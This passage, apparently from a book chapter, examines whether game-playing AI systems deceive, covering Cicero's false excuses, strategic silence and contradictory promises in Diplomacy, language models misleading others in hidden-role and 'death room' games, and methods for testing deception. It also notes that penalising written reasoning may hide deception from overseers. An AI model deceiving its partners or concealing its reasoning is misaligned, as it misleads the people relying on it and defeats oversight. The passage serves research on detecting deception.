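The record-keeping opponent in the last few games forms its expectations by counting moves. In the board game Diplomacy, players can influence each other's expectations more directly, through friendly gestures and words. Seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. Every turn they negotiate, write orders for their armies and fleets, and reveal the orders simultaneously. A player wins by capturing enough regions called supply centres. The players start roughly equal, so they need allies to get ahead, but each wants to win alone, so the alliances eventually break.

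### A friendly neighbour in Gunboat Diplomacy

In a version called Gunboat Diplomacy, the rules forbid messages, and players have to guess each other's intentions from the moves. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained a program called Diplodocus for this version. They argue that self-play alone is not enough in a game that involves cooperating with humans. Copies that train together might, for example, settle on ways of cooperating that no human would recognise. Roughly speaking, their method therefore looks for the policy with the highest

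average reward − λ × distance from human play.

A network that imitates human players supplies the "human play", and λ sets the penalty for departing from it. The training produces a model of how humans play and a program that responds well to that model. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than anyone else who played more than two games.

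Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Meta's other Diplomacy program, Cicero, describes one of his games against Diplodocus in an account that Dharna and colleagues published in 2026. He played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Early on, Diplodocus moved into one of Austria's home centres, where a power builds its new units. Players often treat that as an act of war. But Diplodocus then built two fleets and repeatedly gave Zijlstra's units "support holds", orders that help another player's unit keep its place if attacked. The support holds served no tactical purpose, and Zijlstra took both them and the fleets as signs that Diplodocus wanted to work with him. He began to cooperate and left himself slightly open, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

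It is natural to read this as a planned betrayal, in which Diplodocus made the friendly moves to get Zijlstra to lower his guard. But a program that simply took the best action each turn could have played the same way. Suppose Italy's average share of the final score depends on Austria's attitude as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Italy stays friendly | Italy attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Austria is hostile | 10% | 8% |
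| Austria is friendly but guarded | 20% | 12% |
| Austria is friendly and exposed | 20% | 35% |

Italy should try to win over a hostile Austria even if Austria will never leave itself open to attack, because a friend who stays guarded is worth 20% and an enemy 10%. If Austria later does leave itself open, attacking is worth more than the alliance. The program can therefore befriend Austria and later attack it without ever planning a betrayal.

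The two readings differ less than they seem to, because the value function takes account of what usually happens later. If one friendly Austria in three eventually exposes itself, friendship is worth ⅔ × 20 + ⅓ × 35 = 25%. The friendly moves then raise Italy's share by 15 points, 5 of which come from the chance to attack a friend. Training would favour the support holds partly because they lead people to lower their guard, even if nothing in the program represents a betrayal when it makes them. That would count as deception in the wide sense from the earlier section. We can't tell from Zijlstra's account whether the real figures looked like this, because it covers a single game as he remembers it, and both readings predict the attack he describes.

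Diplodocus made other strange moves that misled nobody. In one game it played England and abandoned its entire homeland, so it could not build new units. It later fought its way back and finished in an extremely strong position. Everyone could see the empty home centres, and nothing in the account suggests that the plan depended on an opponent being misled. According to Zijlstra, Diplodocus often gave up areas that humans consider vital and pushed into others that were easier to defend. He now does the same when attacked, heading for Scandinavia or Iberia instead of protecting his home centres first.

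As Germany, traditionally a land power, Diplodocus built mainly fleets and attacked Scandinavia. Fleets are little use for defending Germany, so France could have attacked its weak western border. Most French players didn't, because they thought a Germany with fleets was no threat to them. The opening is also a signal that is hard to fake, since Germany gives up most of its ability to fight France on land. Zijlstra calls it a strong pitch for an alliance. He suspects that playing the full opening would improve his average result, but he still won't do it because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in. Dharna and colleagues see this as a general difference between programs trained on reward, which aim for the best average result, and people, who give extra weight to the worst case.

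### Why Cicero went silent

Cicero plays the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in ordinary English. Meta entered it in an online league in 2022, where it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

Cicero first decides on a set of moves. A language model then writes several possible messages that fit those moves, and a filter checks whether sending each one would benefit Cicero. Zijlstra says that Cicero therefore generally didn't lie about what it was doing, and that this design made good strategic sense because each lie makes the other player less likely to believe the next one, so lies only work if players use them sparingly.

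Suppose Cicero, playing France, has decided to attack England. The language model writes messages that fit this plan, and any that mention the attack would warn England. The filter rejects them all, so Cicero sends nothing. Zijlstra describes Cicero going silent like this when it was about to attack a player or do something that would annoy them. It also sometimes stopped replying when an ally turned down its plan and suggested a worse one.

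On the next turn, Cicero often resumed the conversation by apologising for missing the other player's message and claiming that it would have ordered different moves if it had read it sooner. Zijlstra presumes that Cicero learned this from human games, where people often make such excuses after a silence. The other player often forgave the move as an honest mistake and kept cooperating, while Cicero was now in a much better position. The excuse worked less well if Cicero repeated it to the same player.

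The excuse was false, because Cicero had withheld its reply for strategic reasons. The design did not prevent this because tying messages to planned moves makes Cicero accurate about what it will do next, but does not constrain what it says about why it did something last turn.

The silence is arguably more deceptive than the excuse, even though it contains no false statement. An ally who hears nothing may go on believing that the alliance holds, and Cicero gains from that belief. The filter withholds the message because sending it would make Cicero's position worse. The excuse may have been just a common phrase that the language model repeated, although the filter may also have passed it because it helped Cicero.

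### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Meta's researchers wrote that they had trained Cicero to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and one of them said that Cicero would never intentionally backstab an ally. Part of its training used only a "truthful" subset of human messages. In *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues argue that these efforts failed. In transcripts of Cicero's games, they found many deceptions that Meta's paper had not reported.

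Their strongest example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues point out that Cicero can't have changed its plan after making the promise, because it had already agreed to the invasion with Germany.

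Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. Playing as Austria, it broke a non-aggression pact. When the Russian player asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to attack first. After a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

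Cicero's design ties each message to its current plan, and it makes a new plan as the game changes, so it can make a promise that fits its plan and break it a turn later. The broken pacts may have happened this way. They show that Cicero was an unreliable ally, but not that it meant to break its word when it gave it. Cicero's excuse about a girlfriend was false, but a language model that imitates human players might well produce such an excuse, and it isn't clear that Cicero gained anything by it beyond seeming human.

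The promise to England is harder to explain away. Someone defending Meta could reply that the conversation with Germany is only messages, and that the moves Cicero had planned when it wrote to England might not have included the invasion. Only a record of those planned moves could show whether they did. But the promise would have misled England either way, and a program that can make opposite promises to two neighbours in the same negotiation is not honest in the sense that matters to its allies.

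Park and colleagues selected their examples, so we can't use them to estimate how often Cicero did such things. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They organised 24 games in which two to four humans played alongside several copies of Cicero. The humans knew they were facing a program, but not which players it controlled. They marked every message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and every message they received as true or a lie. Cicero won 20 of the games.

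The researchers then trained software to extract promised moves from the messages and compare them with the orders that followed. If Germany agrees to move to Sweden and doesn't, the software records a broken commitment:

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Messages the recipient took for lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 0.76% | 14.4% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 1.5% | 7.1% |
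| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% | – |

By this count Cicero broke its word half as often as humans did with each other, but people suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. Their suspicions are poor evidence of lying, since recipients caught only five of the 45 lies that humans admitted telling one another. Humans lied more to Cicero, in about 5% of their messages to it compared with about 2% of their messages to other humans.

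The software also miscounts. When Wongkamjan and colleagues checked a sample, only 51% of the commitments it had recorded as broken really were, and it had found 71% of the broken commitments in the sample. More importantly, it looks only for promises about particular moves, so it misses a player who agrees to an alliance and then betrays it, and it doesn't count silence. Cicero could therefore score well on this measure and still do most of what Park and colleagues accuse it of.

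It is also uncertain how much Cicero gained from talking. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between copies of Cicero in which only three of the seven could communicate. The most useful form of communication added an estimated 0.2 supply centres, which they could not distinguish from zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Against humans, Cicero succeeded in about 11% of its attempts to talk someone into a move, compared with 21% for humans persuading other humans. Park and colleagues say that repeated deception helped Cicero win the North Sea game overwhelmingly. That may be true, but Cicero usually wins by good tactics, and we can't tell from a transcript how the game would have gone if England had known the truth.

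Meta's description therefore seems a fair account of what Cicero said about its next moves, but misleading about how it behaved as an ally. Its designers had ruled out one way of deceiving people, but the rest of the system still chose messages for their effect on the game.

### Games in which someone has to lie

Cicero was built for one game, but a general-purpose language model can play almost any game whose rules fit into a prompt. In 2025 and 2026, many researchers tested such models on hidden-role games such as Among Us, in which a few players are secretly "impostors" who kill the rest of the crew one by one. The crew win by completing their tasks or by voting out the impostors, so the impostors have to talk the others out of suspecting them.

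In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran a text version of the game 1,100 times with four to eight players, all controlled by Meta's Llama 3.2. Another model, Gemini, classified 91.2% of the deceptive statements as equivocation (vague or evasive language), 2.2% as falsification and 0.7% as concealment. An impostor was much more likely to give a vague answer, such as that it had been near the storage room but hadn't really seen anything, than to invent an alibi.

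Equivocation was more frequent in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. It could also be that players simply talked more in those games, since every ejection requires a meeting and every meeting produces more talk. None of the three kinds of deception reliably predicted who won. The low figure for concealment depends on what counts as concealment, because an impostor who proposes checking another room is also concealing a murder.

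Other studies measure how well models play deceptive roles. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), Kao, Vats and Davis had OpenAI's GPT-4o play 35 games of Mafia, a similar game with two secret killers among ten players. A second model then read the transcripts and tried to name the killers. It named at least one correctly in 52% of the transcripts, compared with 59% for games between humans. Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceive better than people. But the models' messages averaged 110 words and the humans' six, so the second model was judging very different kinds of text. The study also defines everything a killer says as a lie, even true remarks.

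Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, warn against that shortcut. They analysed 150 Chinese games of Werewolf, another relative of Mafia, in which 12 models played. The wolves used more emotional language than the villagers, but almost all of the difference came from one word, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence". Cui and colleagues point out that a wolf may state facts, a villager may be mistaken, and wolves know things that villagers don't. The difference in language between the two roles therefore need not be a sign of lying.

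These games can show how a model lies and how well, but even a perfect count of its lies would not show that it tends to deceive. The rules make one player an impostor who must avoid detection, so a model that lies in that role is following instructions. To find out whether a model will deceive without being told to, researchers need a game in which it could also do reasonably well by being honest.

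### Games that leave the choice open

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which four models meet in a virtual world with three rooms that contain food and a fourth called the "death room". A player alone in a food room scores 2 points, two players who share one score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. Anyone in the death room loses 1 point. One player learns from the game which room is the death room, and the others don't know that anyone has this information. The players talk for 35 seconds, then have another 35 seconds in which they can also vote for a room.

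If each player takes a different room, three of them score 2 and one loses 1, for a total of 5. If they all know which room to avoid, four players have to fit into three food rooms. At best, two score 2 and two share a room for 1 each, for a total of 6. A warning therefore helps the group, but it lowers the informed player's average from 2 to 1.5, unless that player claims a room first.

Eight models took turns as the informed player, with 49 games each. Three other models labelled the messages without knowing who was informed, and a fixed set of rules combined their labels with the players' votes. By this method, the informed player behaved deceptively in 73% of games, but the models differed enormously:

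| Informed model | Deceptive games | Most common behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | Proposed the death room to another player (90%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | Proposed the death room to another player (82%) |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | Stayed silent or endorsed a plan that put another player in the death room (69%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6% | Said which room was the death room (78%) |

Casey and colleagues use a broad definition of deception that includes withholding information the others need. They also acknowledge that every player is prompted to maximise its score and that the informed player is told its knowledge is secret. A model could reasonably take that as an instruction to say nothing, so Grok's silence is weak evidence of a tendency to deceive. Proposing the death room to another player is stronger evidence, because keeping the secret doesn't require it and the suggestion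 only works on a player who thinks the room is as likely to contain food as any other.

The models gained surprisingly little by deceiving the others. The informed player got a food room to itself in 91% of games, and being honest hardly changed that rate. One reason is that the others often didn't believe a warning. Even when the informed player named the death room, at least one player entered it in 81% of games. Players who openly doubted an honest warning entered the death room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for those who didn't.

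Honesty was a bigger disadvantage in a separate experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, playing against more trusting opponents. The model normally deceived them in 86% of games and had a food room to itself in 80%. Casey and colleagues then adjusted the model's internal signals in a direction associated with honesty. At the strongest setting, it never deceived its opponents and was alone in a food room in only 27% of games. They can't rule out that the adjustment also made the model play worse, but they found no sign of this in its moves.

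Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models when Casey and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt telling all four players that one of them knew the death room, without saying which. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 90% to 0% and Claude Opus 5 from 100% to 18%, while Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 continued to deceive in most games. Telling the informed player that the death room was permanently fatal made a substantial difference only to Claude Opus 5, which still deceived in 76% of games. The 73% rate therefore applies only to these models in this game with this prompt, but it does show that several of them will mislead other players without being given the role of a liar.

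*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a longer game. Twenty copies of OpenAI's gpt-5-mini manage industry, armies and a shared environment for up to 40 turns. They can attack their neighbours, and in some versions they announce each turn whom they will attack next, if anyone. When the players had not been given permission to lie, 44% of their announcements did not match what they did on the following turn. The figure rose to 65% when the prompt said that lying was allowed.

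Bhandary and colleagues call every mismatch a lie, but they didn't check what the player intended when it made the announcement. By the next turn, the target may have built up its army or a weaker target may have appeared, so the player may have changed its plan. Players had equally good reasons to change plans in both versions, so the extra 21 points are more likely to include deliberate deception, but they came only after the prompt had raised the idea of lying. The 44% is best read as an upper limit on how often these models lied unprompted.

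The kinds of mismatch support the same conclusion. Most were threats that the player did not carry out or attacks on a different target from the one it had named. Promising peace and then attacking, the most obviously useful lie in such a game, made up no more than about 2% of announcements. When players were allowed to lie, the share of attacks on a different target doubled from 17% to 34%, but the share of false peace promises stayed almost unchanged.

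### What a statement adds as evidence

Zijlstra understood the support holds as an offer to work together, but no one can say exactly what Diplodocus was offering or for how long. It may have planned to cooperate until it attacked. A promise to defend England if anyone invades the North Sea is precise enough to check against the information the program had, its plans and its actions.

Checking what the program did is the easiest method, and both Wongkamjan's software and the sustainability game rely on it. It finds broken promises but can't distinguish a lie from a change of plan, because that requires knowing what the program planned when it made the promise. Cicero makes this unusually easy to check because it chooses its moves before it writes about them, and Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded those moves. A general-purpose language model has no separate list of planned moves to consult.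 It can write out its reasoning, but researchers would first have to establish that the reasoning is reliable.

Four Bridges avoids the problem by testing statements about a fact instead of a plan. The informed player learns from the game which room is deadly, so if it calls that room safe, the false statement can't be the result of a changed plan or a wrong prediction.

But the models seldom said anything so clearly false. Casey and colleagues put only one of their 392 standard games in the category of false statements about a room's safety or the player's own knowledge. The impostors in Among Us mostly equivocated, and Cicero went silent. Looking only for false statements would have missed most of the misleading behaviour in all three games.

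A direct question makes such behaviour easier to check. When the players in Four Bridges knew that one of them was informed, they seemed to press each other harder to say who it was. The number of games classified under false statements then rose from 1 to 42, although deception overall became much rarer. In 39 of the 42, the informed player denied knowing which room was the death room.

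## How could an observer tell the explanations apart?

A move on a board can't be checked against the facts the way a statement in Four Bridges can. An observer usually has only the record of the game, and even a complete record would not be enough to determine a move's purpose, because the same moves fit many combinations of goal, planning ability and belief.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this for goals. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Suppose a chess player can capture a queen and win, or ignore it and lose, and captures it. At least two descriptions fit:

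| What the player wants | How the player chooses | Move |
|---|---|---|
| To win (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) | The move with the highest expected reward | Captures the queen |
| To lose (−1 for a win, +1 for a loss) | The move with the lowest expected reward | Captures the queen |

The second description is absurd, but it predicts the same move as the first in every position of every game, so watching more games will never rule it out. Any goal fits any policy if the planner is strange enough. For example, a planner could always produce the moves the observer saw, whatever the reward is.

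Observers can't tell the explanations apart just by choosing the simplest description. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Changing the sign of both adds almost nothing to that length, and some of the shortest descriptions are useless, such as an agent that wants to do exactly what it does. A description that matches how we judge people has to be longer, because it must specify which mistakes they make and how bad those mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which goals are plausible and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't get these from observation alone.

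This matters less if we only want to predict the next move. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the same result, points out that when two physical theories always make the same predictions, we can use either. But to help the chess player, we would need to know whether the player wanted to win.

The explanations of strange moves are usually easier to separate than these two descriptions. When a pool shark misses a shot, a spectator can't tell whether he is a good player who wants to look bad or a bad player who wants to pot the ball, but the two play differently when they play for money. Observers of game programs also have an advantage over observers of people, because the designers wrote the reward and often the search. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is a good reason not to infer a goal directly from a move, but we can still create situations in which two realistic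 explanations predict different moves.

### When the stronger player is probably right

Without such a test, an observer might trust the stronger player, as Yudkowsky recommended. He calls the property that would justify this trust "instrumental efficiency". *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site he contributed to, defines a program as instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if its strategy always does at least as well, by the program's own preferences, as the best strategy the observer can think of. Such a program may still make mistakes, but the observer can't spot them.

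Arbital compares this with the stock market. Share prices are often wrong, but someone who claims to know that a large company's shares will rise by 10% next month is probably mistaken, because other traders would already have acted on that knowledge.

The rule's scope is less clear. In his 2016 article, Yudkowsky applied it to chess programs even when the observer is the best human player. Arbital recommends the rule to ordinary people, but says that chess programs are not yet so good that every apparent mistake must be secretly clever. Leela's missed checkmate and KataGo's lost rings support Arbital's more cautious version.

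Whether an expert should trust a program over their own judgment depends on the kind of position. Suppose an expert and a program disagreed about 100 moves, and later analysis supported the program 95 times. With no other information, the expert should trust the program in the next disagreement. But if none of those 100 positions contained a ring, the record is weak evidence about whom to trust in a position that does.

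When the rule fails, observers can still disagree about a lot, as they did over AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game against Lee Sedol. In *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, a forum thread from the time of the match, commenters with the same game record explained the losing moves differently. One defended them as desperate attempts that did AlphaGo no harm. Another replied that one of the moves was simply bad, not a desperate attempt. A third guessed that the moves would have improved AlphaGo's chances against another AlphaGo. Someone objected that AlphaGo had used up threats it might have needed later, which would not have helped against any opponent. That objection is the most useful contribution, because the commenter worked out which moves an explanation should have produced.

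Even where the rule holds, it doesn't help an observer decide whether a move is deceptive. "The program made this move because it leads to a win" is true of both a sound sacrifice and a successful bluff.

### Changing the replies and the opponent

Researchers can check whether a move relies on a mistake by the opponent by comparing it with the best available move, assuming perfect replies to both. If the two are worth the same, the move does not depend on misleading anyone. If the unusual move is worth less, it may be a trap, an error or an attempt at another goal, and researchers can't tell which from this comparison alone.

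Outside small games, an observer has to get the perfect replies from another program, which may have the same blind spot. KataGo, for example, would have evaluated the ring attack poorly. It is safer to use several programs that work in different ways, and to search further from the positions both before and after the move.

When information is hidden, researchers need to evaluate the policy instead of a single move. To find out whether DeepNash's chases with a Scout are a weakness, for example, they would have to count how often it chases with a Scout and with a 10 in similar positions, then train an opponent to exploit the difference.

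An observer can tell traps from errors by changing the opponent. A trap does better than the safe move against opponents who usually miss the right reply, and worse against those who usually find it. An error does worse than the safe move against both. A move that works against only one program is probably exploiting a fault in that program, as the attack on KataGo does.

Such comparisons need many games. If each move wins about half the time and there are no draws, it takes about 800 games with each move to distinguish a difference of 5 percentage points from luck. Two programs can play these games overnight, but a human player such as Lee Sedol could not play 1,600 games to test Move 37.

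Researchers can also change what the program assumes about its opponent and see whether it chooses a different move. In Leela, the contempt setting controls how much weaker the opponent is assumed to be. If a retreat disappears when the setting is zero, the move probably depended on the assumption that the opponent was weaker. If the retreat remains, it may be sound play for the side with less material.

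### Showing the opponent the truth

Researchers can test whether a move benefits from a false belief by correcting that belief. In a game with hidden pieces, they can correct it in two ways, which test different things.

An observer can reveal the hidden piece to the opponent without informing DeepNash. If DeepNash then chases with a Scout that the opponent has secretly seen, the opponent will not send its Spy, and the drop in DeepNash's results measures how much DeepNash gained from the opponent's ignorance. This test shows the benefit of the false belief, but not why DeepNash made the move.

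Researchers could also mark the Scout as identified in DeepNash's record of what its opponent knows, and leave the rest of the position unchanged. If DeepNash then stopped chasing, that would be good evidence that it chases because the opponent doesn't know the piece is a Scout. This would not quite prove that DeepNash chases to mislead, since an identified Scout is also less useful for later surprises. Researchers could check this by comparing moves that suggest a strong piece with moves that merely keep the Scout hidden.

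In chess and Go, where no information is hidden, researchers can show the opponent the refutation of a trap or give a program more time to find it. Wang and colleagues did the latter by having KataGo search longer in positions it had misplayed.

### An automatic check for deception

For very small games, a computer can do all of these comparisons at once. The definition of deception that Sahbane and colleagues apply to their war game depends only on how players would behave in different circumstances, so they turned it into an algorithm. Its inputs are the rules of the game, both players' policies, an honest policy for comparison and a claim such as "the defender is strong".

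The algorithm checks every possible combination of hidden facts and classifies the policy as deceptive if all three conditions of the definition hold in at least one. The war game has two combinations, a strong defender and a weak one. In the reporting game, an adviser tells a bettor which of three numbers to bet on. This game has six combinations, because for each of the three numbers the adviser may or may not gain from a wrong bet.

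Sahbane and colleagues then trained players in three ways. One had no restriction. Another learned in a version of the game where its actions could not influence the other player. The third used "shielding", which runs the deception check on each improved policy and rejects the policy if it fails:

| Training | War game | Reporting game |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Deceptive, highest reward | Deceptive, highest reward |
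| No influence on the other player | Honest, best honest reward | Honest, learned nothing useful |
| Shielding | Honest, best honest reward | Honest, best honest reward |

Training without influence failed in the reporting game. The adviser earns points only through what the bettor does, so removing its influence stopped it from giving useful advice as well as from lying. Therefore, if a program no longer learns a strange move when it can't influence its opponent, the move was probably meant to help or harm the opponent. This doesn't show that it was meant to mislead.

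These were proofs of concept. Each player made one decision, the second player's policy never changed, and the algorithm could examine every case. A Stratego player can arrange their 40 pieces in about 10³³ ways, so researchers would have to test a sample, as Sahbane and colleagues suggest for larger problems. Choosing an honest policy for comparison would be harder. An honest adviser reports the number it saw, but it's unclear what an honest player would do with a Scout in Stratego or a trap in chess.

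### What training could have rewarded

Researchers can also examine a program's training reward and opponents. Leela's odds networks trained against a human-like opponent, so they could learn to provoke human mistakes, while self-play gave AlphaGo little incentive to confuse people. One commenter in the AlphaGo thread mentions that Fan Hui played many games against the program as it improved. His games might have influenced which versions DeepMind kept, but this effect would be weak compared with that of self-play.

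This evidence is more useful for ruling explanations out than for confirming them. A program is unlikely to have learned to seek an effect that training never rewarded. But even if training did reward the effect, the program may have learned something else, as the program in Invest did when it ran to a far corner before collecting from the banker. The best way to find out which explanation is right is to train the program again with one thing changed. For example, if a Stratego program trained against opponents who could see all its pieces never chased with Scouts, the original program probably learned to chase because its opponents couldn't see its pieces.

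### Evidence of planning inside networks

Testing a program from the outside can show that a move helps later, but not whether the program anticipated this. A network might prefer a knight sacrifice because similar positions usually led to wins, or because it worked out the moves that follow. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tried to determine which explanation fits Leela. They removed its search and studied only the network that proposes moves, which has 15 layers and 109 million parameters.

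"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" examines 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In one, White gives up a knight on the square g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Leela's network keeps a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares. If the network only recognised a familiar pattern, there would be no particular reason for the values at h4 to matter when it chooses the knight move.

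To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a copy of each position and altered it slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that the correct move was no longer good. They then copied the internal values for one square from the altered position into Leela's processing of the original. In the tenth layer, copying the values for the square of the player's next move after the sacrifice, h4 in the example, had an average effect large enough to reduce the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square of the immediate move, the most influential other square would on average have reduced it only to about 37%.

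They also found a component that often carries information from the later move's square to the immediate move's square. When they set a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, Leela's confidence in the correct move fell substantially in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a simple predictor, called a probe, to read the player's next move from Leela's internal values, and it was right 92% of the time. A probe given the values of a network with random settings was right only 15% of the time, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles itself.

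Jenner and colleagues studied one line of play in unusually complicated positions, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position or compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extends their work. It reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several possible move sequences, but that its look-ahead varies greatly between positions.

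Even so, finding a plan inside a network does not show that the plan produced the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move that the same network, Leela, would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the move read out from an intermediate layer was the winning one but the final output was different. 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in about two thirds of the puzzles, Leela played a quiet move instead.

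The network's own estimate of the result was better after the winning move in 97% of these puzzles, even though a spectator might take the quiet move it played for patience. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found was also still working. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned to prefer cautious play and overrode the solution. When they adjusted the network's internal values to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment solved 519 more but lost 129 that Leela had solved before, so caution is sometimes right.

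They also ruled out the possibility that Leela had been trained to make these quiet moves. On each forgotten puzzle, they ran the search that produces Leela's training examples, and on average 93% of its attempts went to the winning move. The quiet moves are therefore errors by the network, which Leela usually corrects when it has enough time to search.

### Steps that buy time to think

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a program that sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level. The program has no opponent to mislead, and the circles don't move any boxes.

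The program's network carries information over from one step to the next, so each extra step gives it more time to compute. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network represents a plan, which they could use to predict the program's actions about 50 steps ahead. The plan becomes longer and better during the first few steps. They concluded that the program circles to gain computing time and that training rewards this. If each step subtracts 0.1 points and solving the puzzle adds 10, three steps spent circling raise the expected score when they increase the chance of a solution by more than 3 percentage points.

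A good way to test this explanation is to give the program the extra computing time without the circling. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar experiment, in which researchers forced a Sokoban program to stand still for five steps before each of 1,000 puzzles. Its internal plan improved in every layer of the network while it waited. In a game with an opponent, a spectator could easily have mistaken the circling for a feint.

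### Ideas that grandmasters could learn

Schut and colleagues tried to find chess ideas in AlphaZero that people didn't already have. They looked for patterns in the network's internal values that distinguished the continuations its search preferred from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that another network could learn from examples and that did not appear in human games. Four grandmasters tried to solve positions related to these patterns, studied AlphaZero's choices in other examples, and then did better on a new set.

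This suggests that at least some of AlphaZero's odd-looking moves follow ideas that apply to many positions. However, the test involved only four players, and a grandmaster may learn when AlphaZero would choose a move without learning how it found that move. As Jenner and colleagues point out, the research did not specifically look for search or look-ahead inside the network.

None of this work shows that a network represents what its opponent believes. Sokoban has no opponent. In Leela's puzzles, the square of the opponent's reply was not as important as the square of Leela's own next move, perhaps because the reply was usually obvious. In any case, a network could predict a reply without representing the belief behind it.

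To test whether a network represents its opponent's beliefs, researchers would need positions where those beliefs are false. In Stratego, they could compare two games that reach the same arrangement of pieces, with earlier moves that make a Scout look like a 10 in one game and like a Scout in the other. They could train a probe to detect this difference in the network's internal values, then change those values so that the network treats the opponent as knowing the piece is a Scout. If the network stopped bluffing but still handled its own Scout correctly, that would be strong evidence that it uses a representation of the opponent's belief. The probe alone would not be enough for DeepNash, because the network's input already contains much of the information the probe would detect.

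### Anecdotes and written reasoning

Without tests of this kind, researchers may rely too much on striking examples. Summerfield and colleagues, in *Lessons from a Chimp*, warn against this in research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. They argue that the researchers who tried to teach apes language in the 1970s relied too much on anecdotes, attributed human abilities to the animals too readily, and often lacked a clear theory to test, and they see the same problems in work on AI. A transcript may look like a plot, but without a comparison nobody knows whether the system would have written the same thing if it had nothing to gain.

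The warning applies equally to Diplodocus's apparent betrayal of Austria and to DeepNash's bluffs, which we know from only a few games.

One reply is that an anecdote can still show that something is possible and suggest what to test. A chimpanzee may never repeat an unexpected sign in the same circumstances, but researchers who have a copy of a program can restore the exact position, change one piece and run it a thousand times. The attack on KataGo began as an odd strategy that turned up in training, and controlled matches then showed when it worked. This justifies collecting anecdotes, but not drawing conclusions from them alone. Outsiders who have only a few published games and no access to the program also can't run these tests.

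The reasoning that a language model writes before it moves is some evidence of why it made the move. If a model playing Diplomacy writes that it will promise England peace so that England moves its fleet away, then makes the promise and attacks, it would be unreasonable to ignore what it wrote. But the text is also a product of training, and may only be the kind of explanation that people give in such situations, like Cicero's excuse about its girlfriend.

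A clean record of reasoning is weaker evidence than an incriminating one. Suppose that half of a model's misleading moves are deliberate. It mentions misleading the opponent before 60% of the deliberate ones and before 5% of the others. If it mentions misleading, the chance that the move was deliberate is

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 92%.

If it doesn't, the chance is still

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 30%.

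A model can also compute something that never appears in its output, as Leela does in the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues cite research on language models in which false examples in the prompt, or a tendency to agree with the user, overrode a correct answer in the intermediate layers. If developers penalise a model for writing about deception, it may learn to keep deceiving without writing about it.

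Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its decisions by editing that reasoning. For example, they could replace "England doesn't know about the attack" with "England knows about the attack" and let the model continue. If its message to England stays the same, the sentence probably had little effect on the decision.

### Five moves under five tests

The table applies the tests to five moves from earlier sections. "Known" means someone has observed or calculated the result, although for Deep Blue this depends on its engineers' accounts. "Predicted" means the result follows from the best current explanation, but nobody has tested it.

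Move 37 shows why the distinction is useful. Quartz's *It's not a human move* reported at the time that some people thought the move must be a glitch, and KataGo's later evaluation is good evidence against that explanation. But nobody has tested the move against a range of opponents.

| Move | Against the best replies | Against other opponents | If the opponent knew the truth | Reward and training | Inside the program |
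|---|---|---|---|---|---|
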